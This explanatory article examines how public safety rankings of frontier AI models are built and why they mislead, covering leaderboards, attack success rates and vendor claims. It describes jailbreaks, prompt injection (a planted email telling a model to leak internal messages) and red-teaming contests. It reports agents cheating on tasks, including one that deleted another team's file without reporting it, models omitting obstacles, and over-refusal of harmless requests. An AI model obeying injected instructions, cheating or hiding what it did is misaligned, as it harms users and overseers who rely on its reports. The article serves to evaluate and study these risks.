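# How public safety reputations of frontier AI models form and whether they hold up

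## What it means to call one model safer than another

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each has a safety reputation, meaning what buyers, journalists, officials and the public believe about how safe it is compared with the others. Most people who hold such a belief have never tested a model and have instead read a ranking, a company announcement or a news story. These sources usually draw, directly or indirectly, on a test that someone else ran.

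The claim that Claude Fable 5 is safer than Grok 4.5 has a serious source, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in July. It reported the results of running the same attacks on four models. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack. For Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a reliable way to break each one for under $300. The tests measured how hard it is to trick a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. People tend to drop that detail when they repeat the result, and without it "safer" could mean at least five things.

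### Five meanings of "safer"

In the simplest sense, a safer model is one that refuses more harmful requests. Testers write such requests, give them to the model unaltered and count the refusals. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test requests or tasks with a rule for scoring each response as safe or unsafe. A safety leaderboard is a published table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A model that refused everything would top a leaderboard that counted only these refusals, so some testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the ratings firm Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that combines both measures and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

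The FAR.AI result instead concerns whether a model withstands jailbreaks, which are inputs that get it to help with something its developer means it to refuse. Searching for jailbreaks is one form of red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. A model that refuses every plainly worded request can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, because nobody is trying to get around its refusals in the plain test. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, single jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests in a domain, and required them to work on more than three quarters of the requests. Such attacks test the model's safeguards, which are any defences against misuse, whether the developer trained them into the model or added them around it as filters or monitors.

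In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants an email summarised, where the email contains hidden instructions to send out the company's recent internal messages. The user has asked for nothing harmful and is the victim. A company that lets a model read its incoming mail may care far more about this risk than about how the model handles questions about weapons.

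"Safer" can also mean that a model behaves well as an agent, when it uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent may misbehave even without an attacker. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in safety testing, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Single attempts to get the same model's help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time. There is no obvious way to combine the two rates into one measure of safety.

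Finally, people call a model safer because they think the company that makes it is careful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts grade AI companies on matters such as transparency and governance. Krishan (2026) reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition and put Anthropic first, while criticising its "questionable military engagements". Such a grade rates the company, but every model the company sells benefits from it, including the weak ones.

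"Safer" has at least five meanings, and even within one of them, whether a model is safer depends on the behaviour being compared. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, August 2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Transluce of how chatbots treat users in mental distress, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide outright, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress was apparent.

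### When the meanings disagree

These distinctions matter because a model that does well in one sense does not always do well in the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides an example, comparing that model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including the developer's own safety test results. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, on its own products. The figures below come from the bare model or from coding and computer-use tools, without the extra monitoring Anthropic applies in production.

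| What Anthropic measured | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 96.34% | 97.46% |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 0.09% | 0.35% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 89.00% | 89.42% |
| Malicious computer-use tasks refused | 93.75% | 81.70% |

The older model is slightly better than Opus 5 at declining harmful requests, by a margin larger than the statistical error Anthropic reports. Opus 5 is clearly better at refusing malicious tasks when it controls a computer. Anthropic also found Opus 5 more robust to prompt injection on every surface it tested, and called it the company's "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of its behaviour. A writer could truthfully call either model safer, depending on which of these results they cite.

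The neighbouring releases show a similar split. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests but somewhat less robust in several agent settings, including prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports prompt injection results as good as or better than before, but when acting as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Three consecutive upgrades at one company are too few to prove a trade-off, but they are enough to make it unwise to infer one kind of safety from another.

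### A certificate for human rights and history

EuroSafeAI, a research group that publishes through the University of Toronto and says it is based in Zurich, uses "safe" even more broadly. Its *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades 17 models on adherence to human rights principles, endorsement of democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. Only the last criterion looks much like refusing harmful requests. To test historical accuracy, EuroSafeAI assembled 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual and a revisionist account, and examined how far models' answers drifted towards the revisionist one.

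These are reasonable things to want from a model, and a schoolbook publisher might want them more than anything FAR.AI measured, but they are different things. EuroSafeAI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 out of 100 and a B, which stands for "Good", while FAR.AI broke the model's safeguards for under $300. The two results are consistent because a model can be sound on the history of a massacre and still be easy to trick into helping with a cyber attack. A reader who saw only the words "safe AI certificate" could not tell that EuroSafeAI had not tested for the second.

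EuroSafeAI marks its certificate data as preliminary, and its published scores are inconsistent. It describes four equally weighted criteria, but its table lists only three scores per model and averages those for the overall mark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model with an A, has scores of 74, 100 and 68, which average to 81. The table gives DeepSeek V3.2 a B, at 73, but EuroSafeAI's separate *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* for the same model gives it a D, "Poor". The overall mark on that certificate is "NaN / 100" (computer notation for "not a number"), apparently because the historical accuracy score was never filled in. The certificate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has all four scores, and they average to its mark of 78.

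### What an attack success rate counts

Comparisons of jailbreak resistance often rest on one number, the attack success rate. This is the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that an attack succeeded. The judge is the person, program or AI model that decides whether a response counts as unsafe.

Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful goals and makes one attempt at each, and a judge counts 12 of the 100 responses as successes. The attack success rate is 12%, and a lower rate is better for the model.

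Now suppose the tester retries each of the 88 failed goals once, and 8 succeed. The success rate rises from 12% to 20% of the 100 goals. The model is the same, but the attacker had a larger attack budget, which is the number of attempts, the time or the money an attacker is allowed. If the tester divided by attempts instead of goals, the rate would be 20 ÷ 188, or about 11%, which is lower than the original 12% even though the attacker got more out of the model. A stricter judge could also lower the original 12% to 9% by rejecting 3 of the first 12 successes as too vague to be useful.

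Chance also affects the result. If the 100 goals are a random sample of the ones that matter, 12 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 20% (at the usual 95% level).

Anyone reading such a number therefore has to separate two claims, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, distinguish in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The descriptive claim is that one system had a lower rate than another in this test, with these goals and this judge, which is either true or false. The evaluative claim is that the system is therefore safer. This claim extends beyond the attacks that were run and assumes that the judge's rule captures what people mean by safety. Their extreme example is a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. Real judges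 do better, but Chouldechova and colleagues describe them as often highly imperfect and point out that most jailbreaking studies treat safety and refusal as the same thing.

### The model and the service around it

"Claude Fable 5 is safer than Grok 4.5" is also ambiguous because each name can refer to a trained model or to the service customers buy, which includes the model and whatever instructions, filters, monitors and rerouting the company has put around it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer queries on some topics, so a person who asks Fable 5 a dangerous question may get a reply from Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the rerouted queries included certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average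 and admitted that the filter would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Anthropic also offers the same trained model, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved users as Claude Mythos 5. It has continued this arrangement with the November pair, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". FAR.AI's good result for Fable 5 applies to the version with those safeguards in place, and the shared model is not enough reason to assume the result holds for Mythos 5.

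Much smaller changes than a reroute can alter a score. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on long conversations about child safety, both through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, and on claude.ai, its consumer site. The API tests had no standing instructions, while claude.ai adds Anthropic's own. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86% of conversations on the API, the lowest of the five Claude models tested, and in 99% on claude.ai, the highest of the four available there. The margins of error overlap, so neither ranking is secure, and the model's optional reasoning mode was always on at claude.ai but only part of the time on the API. Still, the 13-point jump is real, and a company that builds a children's product on the API starts from the lower figure unless it adds its own protections.

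People can use an open-weight model without going through its maker's service, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Whoever downloads it decides whether to add filters. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without safety classifiers (programs that screen requests or answers) and proprietary models through their makers' own services, to mimic what a motivated attacker would face. The results are a fair guide to misuse by strangers, but a poorer one for a bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters.

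### From a test to a reputation

A safety reputation usually forms in steps, and each step tends to lose some detail. Someone tests a model under particular conditions and reduces the outcome to a score. A headline then reports the result. Whitehead's (2026) *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers how models behave as autonomous agents, a limit stated in the article's description but not in its title. Others then repeat the finding. When Fable 5 came out, Forrester, a firm that advises corporate buyers, published *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, which repeated Anthropic's statement that testing had found no universal jailbreaks. Forrester attributed the statement to Anthropic, but the next person to quote it may not. Finally, someone uses the finding to make a purchase or set a policy. Artificial Analysis says its index should help decision-makers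 choose models, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of public procurement. By then, the official drafting the tender may know only that one model is "safer", and not how many attempts the test allowed, what judged the responses or which filters were active.

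## How safety leaderboards turn test results into a ranking

A safety leaderboard reflects a series of decisions by its operator, who chooses which harms to cover, writes or buys test requests, applies attacks, fixes each model's settings, judges the responses, combines the scores and ranks the models. Two careful operators can decide differently at every step and publish different rankings without either making a mistake.

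### From a list of harms to a table

Many operators start by testing for harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with a nerve agent, because few readers will dispute what the model should have done. Such tests are of little use to someone worried about privacy or political bias, where the right answer depends on context or is disputed. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which describes the industry consortium's AILuminate test, lists as its first limitation that the test covers only the hazards in the consortium's own standard.

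The operator then needs requests to send to the models. Taking them from a public benchmark takes little work and lets other people repeat the test, while writing new ones takes experts and time. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI had experts write 500 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. They paired each prompt with a harmless one so that the test also measures over-refusal.

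The way prompts are written can bias the results. If writers revise each prompt until one particular model fails, that model will look worse than its rivals when they are all tested. For one of its datasets, Scale AI had its red teamers write 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting any model. A colleague who had not seen any model's responses then chose which prompts to keep.

A leaderboard operator can send the requests as written or combine them with attacks, which range from well-known published techniques to new ones that thousands of competitors invent for prize money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranked models by how much a reliable jailbreak would cost.

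The operator also decides how long the model may reason before it answers, what standing instructions it gets and which filters stay on. In the October 2025 edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh with a score of 80.69 out of 100, while the non-reasoning version ranked eleventh with 70.65.

The next step is to judge the responses. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases takes little compute but is crude. Knight and colleagues instead gave each prompt its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, and Scale AI uses a panel of AI models as judges.

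The operator now has hundreds or thousands of verdicts on each model and must combine them into a score. Even a plain average involves a choice. If a model refuses 95% of 500 requests about weapons and 70% of 100 requests about self-harm, the average of the two percentages is 82.5%. Pooling all 600 requests gives 90.8%, because the weapons set then counts five times as much as the self-harm set. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also warn that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. An operator who averages five of them may be measuring one trait four times, while a trait that only the fifth benchmark covers makes up just a fifth of the score.

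A leaderboard's operator has to decide how to treat near ties. In March 2026 F5 Labs ranked one Claude model above another by 96.93 to 96.90. According to its own notes, the scores of three Claude models moved by 1.62 to 2.29 points between February and May, so a gap of 0.03 is too small to show which model is safer. MLCommons instead gives grades, which it sets relative to a group of currently available reference models. A good grade means that a system appears to carry no more risk than the reference group, within the hazards tested, so a weak system could earn one if all the reference models were weak.

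### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. The index combines five evaluations, four of which are public: FORTRESS-AA (named after the test by Knight and colleagues), CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

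The scope is deliberately narrow. Artificial Analysis drew up a list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models, and with support from two dozen other organisations, including Gray Swan and Scale AI. From that list it took only harms that are "near universally condemned" and have no legitimate use. These include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and it left out data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It also postponed testing for malicious tool calls, where an agent uses its software tools to do harm.

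The design is sensible within that scope because it tests each model on both harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm. A model that refuses every request mentioning a pathogen therefore loses marks on the harmless set. The final score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the results on the two sets. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight on refusal by the severity of the harms.

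### How the weight can decide the winner

The simplest mean of this kind is

S = wR + (1 − w)C

where S is the score, R is the share of harmful requests refused, C is the share of harmless requests answered, and w is the weight on refusal, between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5 the two rates count equally, and a refusal-weighted score has w above 0.5.

In an invented example, a strict model A refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 80% of harmless ones, so R = 0.98 and C = 0.80. A more relaxed model B has R = 0.93 and C = 0.97.

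| Weight on refusal (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.950 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.926 | 0.942 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.944 | 0.938 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.962 | 0.934 | A |

The models tie where A's advantage on refusal exactly offsets B's advantage on harmless requests:

0.05w = 0.17(1 − w), so w = 0.17 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.77

At that weight, a one-percentage-point increase in the refusal rate counts as much as a 3.4-point increase in the share of harmless requests answered. Operators will rank A above B only if they give refusal more weight than that, so two operators can rank the models differently even if they agree about every response either model gave.

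No experiment can settle the right value of w, because it depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a frustrated user. A chemistry department and the maker of a homework app for teenagers could reasonably choose different values. The choice also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 in every 10,000 requests were harmful, A would stop an average of 0.5 more harmful requests than B and refuse about 1,700 more harmless ones. The second figure is too high for ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in these tests deal with dangerous subjects and ordinary requests mostly do not. A buyer who has the two separate rates can apply a weight that suits the job, which is impossible with the combined score alone.

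### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan avoids the weighting problem by not combining its results. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Four cover catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and the other five cover more general matters such as security and bias. Each benchmark has its own table, and the front page gives no overall score.

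A combined score would be hard to defend anyway, because it would average results from different sets of tests for different models. In early December 2026, the chemical and biological tables each ranked 54 models, while the table on cheating by agents ranked 20. One new OpenAI model had results from 16 evaluations, and a Google model released the same week had results from eight.

For the chemical and biological tables, Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards in one attempt. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations. The cheating benchmark involves no attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large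 file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the test items private to keep them out of training data. Many of the attacks come from the Arena, a series of public competitions in which people try to break anonymized models, so that a model's reputation doesn't influence who attacks it or how hard they try. Gray Swan has run 19 challenges since September 2024 and paid out over $1 million. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the version that opened in October, which focuses on agents.

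Over 12 days in the November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per 100 messages. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. With this many messages, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, so the ranking reflects what that group could do. Gray Swan also counts every user message as an attempt. Someone who builds up to a break over ten messages adds one success and ten attempts, so a model broken mainly by slow attacks will look stronger on this measure than one broken by a single clever message.

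An attack reused from a competition may suit the weaknesses of the model it was developed against better than those of a rival. Scale AI tried to avoid this problem by telling its writers not to aim at any model. Drawing attacks from contests with many models should reduce the effect, but the test may still favour a new release that no contestant has had the chance to study.

When a tracker has no overall score, whoever writes the headline usually chooses which table readers focus on. Faisal introduced the whole tracker as one that "ranks frontier AI models on how often their agents cheat", but that describes only one of its 17 benchmarks.

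### F5's CASI

The third leaderboard began at CalypsoAI, a security company that F5 acquired in 2025. Its score, CASI, first stood for CalypsoAI Security Index and now stands for Comprehensive AI Security Index. The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. F5 sells the red-teaming product used to produce the scores.

CalypsoAI (2025) designed CASI to replace the attack success rate, which treats every successful attack as equal. The company says CASI takes into account how much damage a successful attack could do (severity), how sophisticated the attack has to be (complexity), and the easiest way through the model's defences, including the computing power an attacker would need (the "defensive breaking point").

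CalypsoAI illustrated the idea with two hypothetical models that have the same attack success rate, 30%. The weak model's failures all come from plain requests. For the strong model, plain requests account for 4 percentage points and complex attacks for the other 26. The weak model scores 56 on CASI and the strong one scores 84.

Neither that explanation nor F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) gives the formula or the weights, so an outsider cannot recompute a score or see how the order would change under other weights. The example allows a rough guess at the weights. If CASI took off a fixed number of points for each percentage point of failure, the weak model's 44 lost points would mean a deduction of about 1.47 points per percentage point of plain-request failure. The strong model's 16 lost points would then leave about 0.39 points per percentage point of complex failure. A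 plain break would count nearly four times as much as a complex one. The real calculation must be more elaborate, because it also includes severity and the breaking point.

A leaderboard can reasonably treat a model that anyone can break as worse than one that only an expert can break, but the four-to-one ratio is much harder to justify. A buyer worried about casual misuse by teenagers might want a higher ratio. An intelligence agency worried about expert attackers might care almost only about the complex attacks, on which the supposedly strong model does worse.

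F5 publishes a second score, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), based on tests in which teams of automated attackers target a whole system over many steps. The score depends on how much ingenuity it takes to break the system, how long the defences last and whether failed attacks reveal anything useful to the attacker. The leaderboard also lists each model's average performance on capability benchmarks and two figures that relate CASI to performance and to cost.

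CASI is designed to change continually. F5 says it adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library every month. In August 2025, CalypsoAI had AI agents produce the entire monthly pack for the first time. The agents reviewed more than 3,000 publications, narrowed them to 300 possible attack types, proposed 20 to the human researchers and generated 10,000 prompts. The average score fell by 12.5%, but the eight models that appeared in both the July and August tables stayed in the same order.

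In June 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini rose from tenth place to fourth on F5 Labs' leaderboard even though its score fell from 87.11 to 82.93, because several rivals fell much further. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, dropped from 92.37 in May to 77.58 in June and was back at 93.18 by August. The trained parameters of a released open-weight model do not change, so the test must have changed unless the model's host altered how it ran. F5 Labs' notes nevertheless described the drop as a decline in the Qwen family and a partial recovery in July as an improvement. A reader would naturally conclude that Alibaba had let the model's security slip and then repaired it.

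The ARS has the opposite problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored exactly 87.34 in all twelve monthly tables from July 2025 to June 2026. New attacks by automated agents would be very unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places each month, so F5 was almost certainly republishing an old score under new dates.

The tables also show only the top ten models, a policy CalypsoAI adopted in April 2025. The model that led the ARS table in July 2026 is missing from August's, and readers cannot tell from the table whether it fell out of the top ten or F5 did not test it. CalypsoAI sensibly advised people to note the version number when they cite a score, but that does not always help, because the CASI table that F5 Labs displays for February 2026 is identical to the one for April.

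### From public test sets to private ones

Gray Swan and F5 designed their leaderboards partly in reaction to earlier tests. In early 2024, three research groups released public jailbreak benchmarks. HarmBench offered a common list of harmful requests for comparing automated attacks. JailbreakBench added an open archive of jailbreak prompts, and StrongREJECT scored how useful a response would be to a wrongdoer, not just whether the model refused.

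In 2024, the main complaint was that nobody used the same test. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results mostly chose their own narrow set of benchmarks. In response, the Stanford team ran five benchmarks, including HarmBench, on 24 models. Open test items were a strength because anyone could inspect the requests and repeat the work.

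Scores then bunched together at the top. A benchmark is saturated when most models do so well that it no longer separates them. On a set of 100 requests, scores of 99 and 98 differ by a single response. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* entry, in a catalogue of benchmarks, marks the test as saturated. The lab's entry for *XSTest*, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, does the same. Tests of hacking ability have also become saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months".

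When a jailbreak test is saturated, its old requests and attacks no longer expose models' weaknesses. Other jailbreaks still work, as the 157,308 breaks in Gray Swan's November competition show.

Test requests published on the open web can also end up in a model's training data without anyone meaning to cheat. The model may then refuse those requests but still answer similar ones worded differently. Developers can also deliberately defend against a published attack. CalypsoAI reported in July 2025 that a well-known attack from early 2024 was becoming less effective, while two attacks it had developed itself still succeeded often. It suspected developers of "teaching to the test". Blocking a known attack makes a model safer against it, but a leaderboard that relies on old attacks will then overstate how well the model resists new ones.

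Harder test items can fix saturation, at least for a while, and keeping items private can slow leaks. Gray Swan keeps its items private, and Scale AI adds a private set of prompts to the public part of FORTRESS. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its separate ranking of model capabilities in October so that 60% of it is now based on private tests or held-out answers. Its Safety Index is more exposed to leaks because four of its five evaluations are public.

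Keeping test questions private has drawbacks. In the October rebuild, Artificial Analysis also corrected ambiguous or erroneous questions in one of its tests. Such mistakes are normal in any large test set, but when the questions are private, only the operator can find them. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a proprietary model through its maker's service requires sending the questions to the maker's servers. After that, their secrecy depends on what the maker does with its logs.

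## How company marketing and company ratings feed a model's reputation

The first safety claims about a new model usually come from its developer, in a launch post and a system card. The developer chooses which tests to report, how many attempts the attacker gets, which safeguards stay on and which other models to include for comparison. Even if every number is accurate, these choices can mislead readers about how the model compares with its rivals.

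### What a launch claim compares

Companies often compare a new model with their own older ones. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date", a ranking among Claude models based on Anthropic's own automated audit. OpenAI's November 2026 launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle such as a missing file. Google described Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet when it launched in November 2025.

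None of these claims compares a model with a competitor's. The company with the least safe models in the industry could truthfully call each new model its safest yet, as long as it kept improving. The claim becomes a comparison with competitors when someone shortens "our safest model" to "the safest model".

Outside tests can compare models from different companies. On Gray Swan's tracker, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, a quarter of the rate for Gemini 4 Neon, which came out the same week. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

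Companies sometimes make claims about the whole industry. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. Neither supports the claim much. A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker, not how hard the safeguards are to bypass, and the policy covers only Anthropic. FAR.AI's results are better evidence, because Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

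Customers may not know when a safeguard is operating. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June without making clear when safeguards were affecting a user's session. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Without notice that a safeguard is active, an outside tester who gets a weak answer can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard limited the response.

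A developer can also make a model look safer by choosing how many attack attempts to report. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, against Gray Swan's automated attacks. In coding environments, the attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. When the model was controlling a computer, the rate was still 0% after 200 attempts. Anthropic published all of these figures, but a company that wanted a better headline could have published only the 4.7% and the 0% without saying anything false.

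### A comparison built from different tests

VentureBeat also tried to do what many buyers do, which is to put two companies' published results side by side. Its table compares Opus 4.5 with several OpenAI models on 16 points. These are two of the rows, with one column left out:

| Row | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, one attempt (coding) | 4.7% | 89%, before patching | Not published |
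| Prompt injection defence | 96% prevented | About 20% of attacks succeeded | 0.86 on a test of which instructions take priority |

GPT-5's 89% rate in the first row makes it look 19 times as easy to attack as Opus 4.5. That figure comes from two outside security firms, SPLX and NeuralTrust, and VentureBeat's text does not describe their work as a coding test. The rate fell below 1% within two weeks, after OpenAI patched the model. If VentureBeat had used the later figure, GPT-5 would have looked harder to attack than Opus 4.5.

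It is also unclear what the 4.7% measures. VentureBeat gives it once as a result in coding environments and again as the model's score on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, so one of the labels may be wrong. On that benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 4.7%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 12.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 21.9%. Lower scores are better, so Anthropic was still ahead, but by a factor of less than five.

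The second row is worse, because its three entries are a prevention rate, an attack success rate and a score on a different kind of test. VentureBeat warns that the methods make direct comparison difficult, but readers can easily miss that warning when someone copies the table into a slide. VentureBeat also advises buyers to ask vendors for success rates at 50 and 200 attempts.

The table also shows why a developer might hesitate to publish a demanding test. In the row for 100 attempts, Anthropic has 63.0% and every OpenAI entry is "Not published". A hurried reader could easily hold the 63.0% against Anthropic, even though no other company in the row disclosed a result.

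### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competitors can get around this problem by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025, and each published its results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company ran its in-house tests on the other's publicly available models, and both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

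The results depended on the behaviour tested. OpenAI found that the Claude models did well at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse.

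Anthropic's tests did not simply favour Claude, which is some reassurance about company-run testing. But both companies knew in advance that they would publish, said they had not aimed for exact like-for-like comparisons, and knew their own models far better than each other's. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was not part of the exercise.

### Testers with something to sell

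Security companies contribute to some public safety ratings of AI models. F5 publishes a leaderboard based on a red-teaming product that it sells. Cisco and CrowdStrike, which both sell security products, supported the list of risks that accompanies Artificial Analysis' Safety Index.

0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* also advertises what the company calls the largest "human-authenticated jailbreak feed". Its live table ranks GPT-5.6 as the third most vulnerable of 22 models, with a 36% attack success rate. FAR.AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, but it was looking for universal jailbreaks, while 0DIN counts every individual probe that succeeds. The 0DIN table also compares unequal tests. GPT-5.6 and the older GPT-5.4 appear next to each other at 36%, although GPT-5.6 faced 1,697 probes and GPT-5.4 faced 1,385.

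A company that sells protection benefits when buyers think models are insecure. It therefore has a reason to make every model look bad but no obvious reason to favour one over another, so this conflict of interest is more likely to distort the scores than the ranking. The ranking is at greater risk when a tester works for some of the developers it ranks, or enters the ranking itself. Both risks apply to Gray Swan. Its attack platform supplied results for Claude Opus 4.5, and it ranks Claude models on its own tracker. In December 2026 it also added a prompt injection result for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet".

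Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, a change log, its chart data and a way to report errors. Keeping models anonymous in its public competitions is probably a stronger protection than the policy, but it doesn't cover how Gray Swan later chooses which attacks to reuse.

The case for using these firms is that few others can do the work. 0DIN has 2,154 active researchers and rejects 82% of the attacks they submit. Gray Swan has collected 8.5 million red-teaming conversations with 147 models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' own industry body, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that a lack of technical standards leads assessors to design their studies inconsistently. Barring every firm with a product to sell would leave buyers with fewer tests and make them more dependent on the developers'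 own. It would be better for these firms to publish enough for others to check their rankings, and 0DIN and F5 could publish more than they do.

### Nonprofits have ties too

Testers that don't sell a product still need funding, and Transluce, the nonprofit behind the study of chatbots and users in distress, is unusually open about its sources. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers as organisations, had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, and refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control.

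For a comparison between Claude and GPT, the difference between those two shares matters as much as their total. Employees of one company gave five times as much as employees of the other. The figures are not evidence that Transluce favours Claude, but readers of its next comparison should know them.

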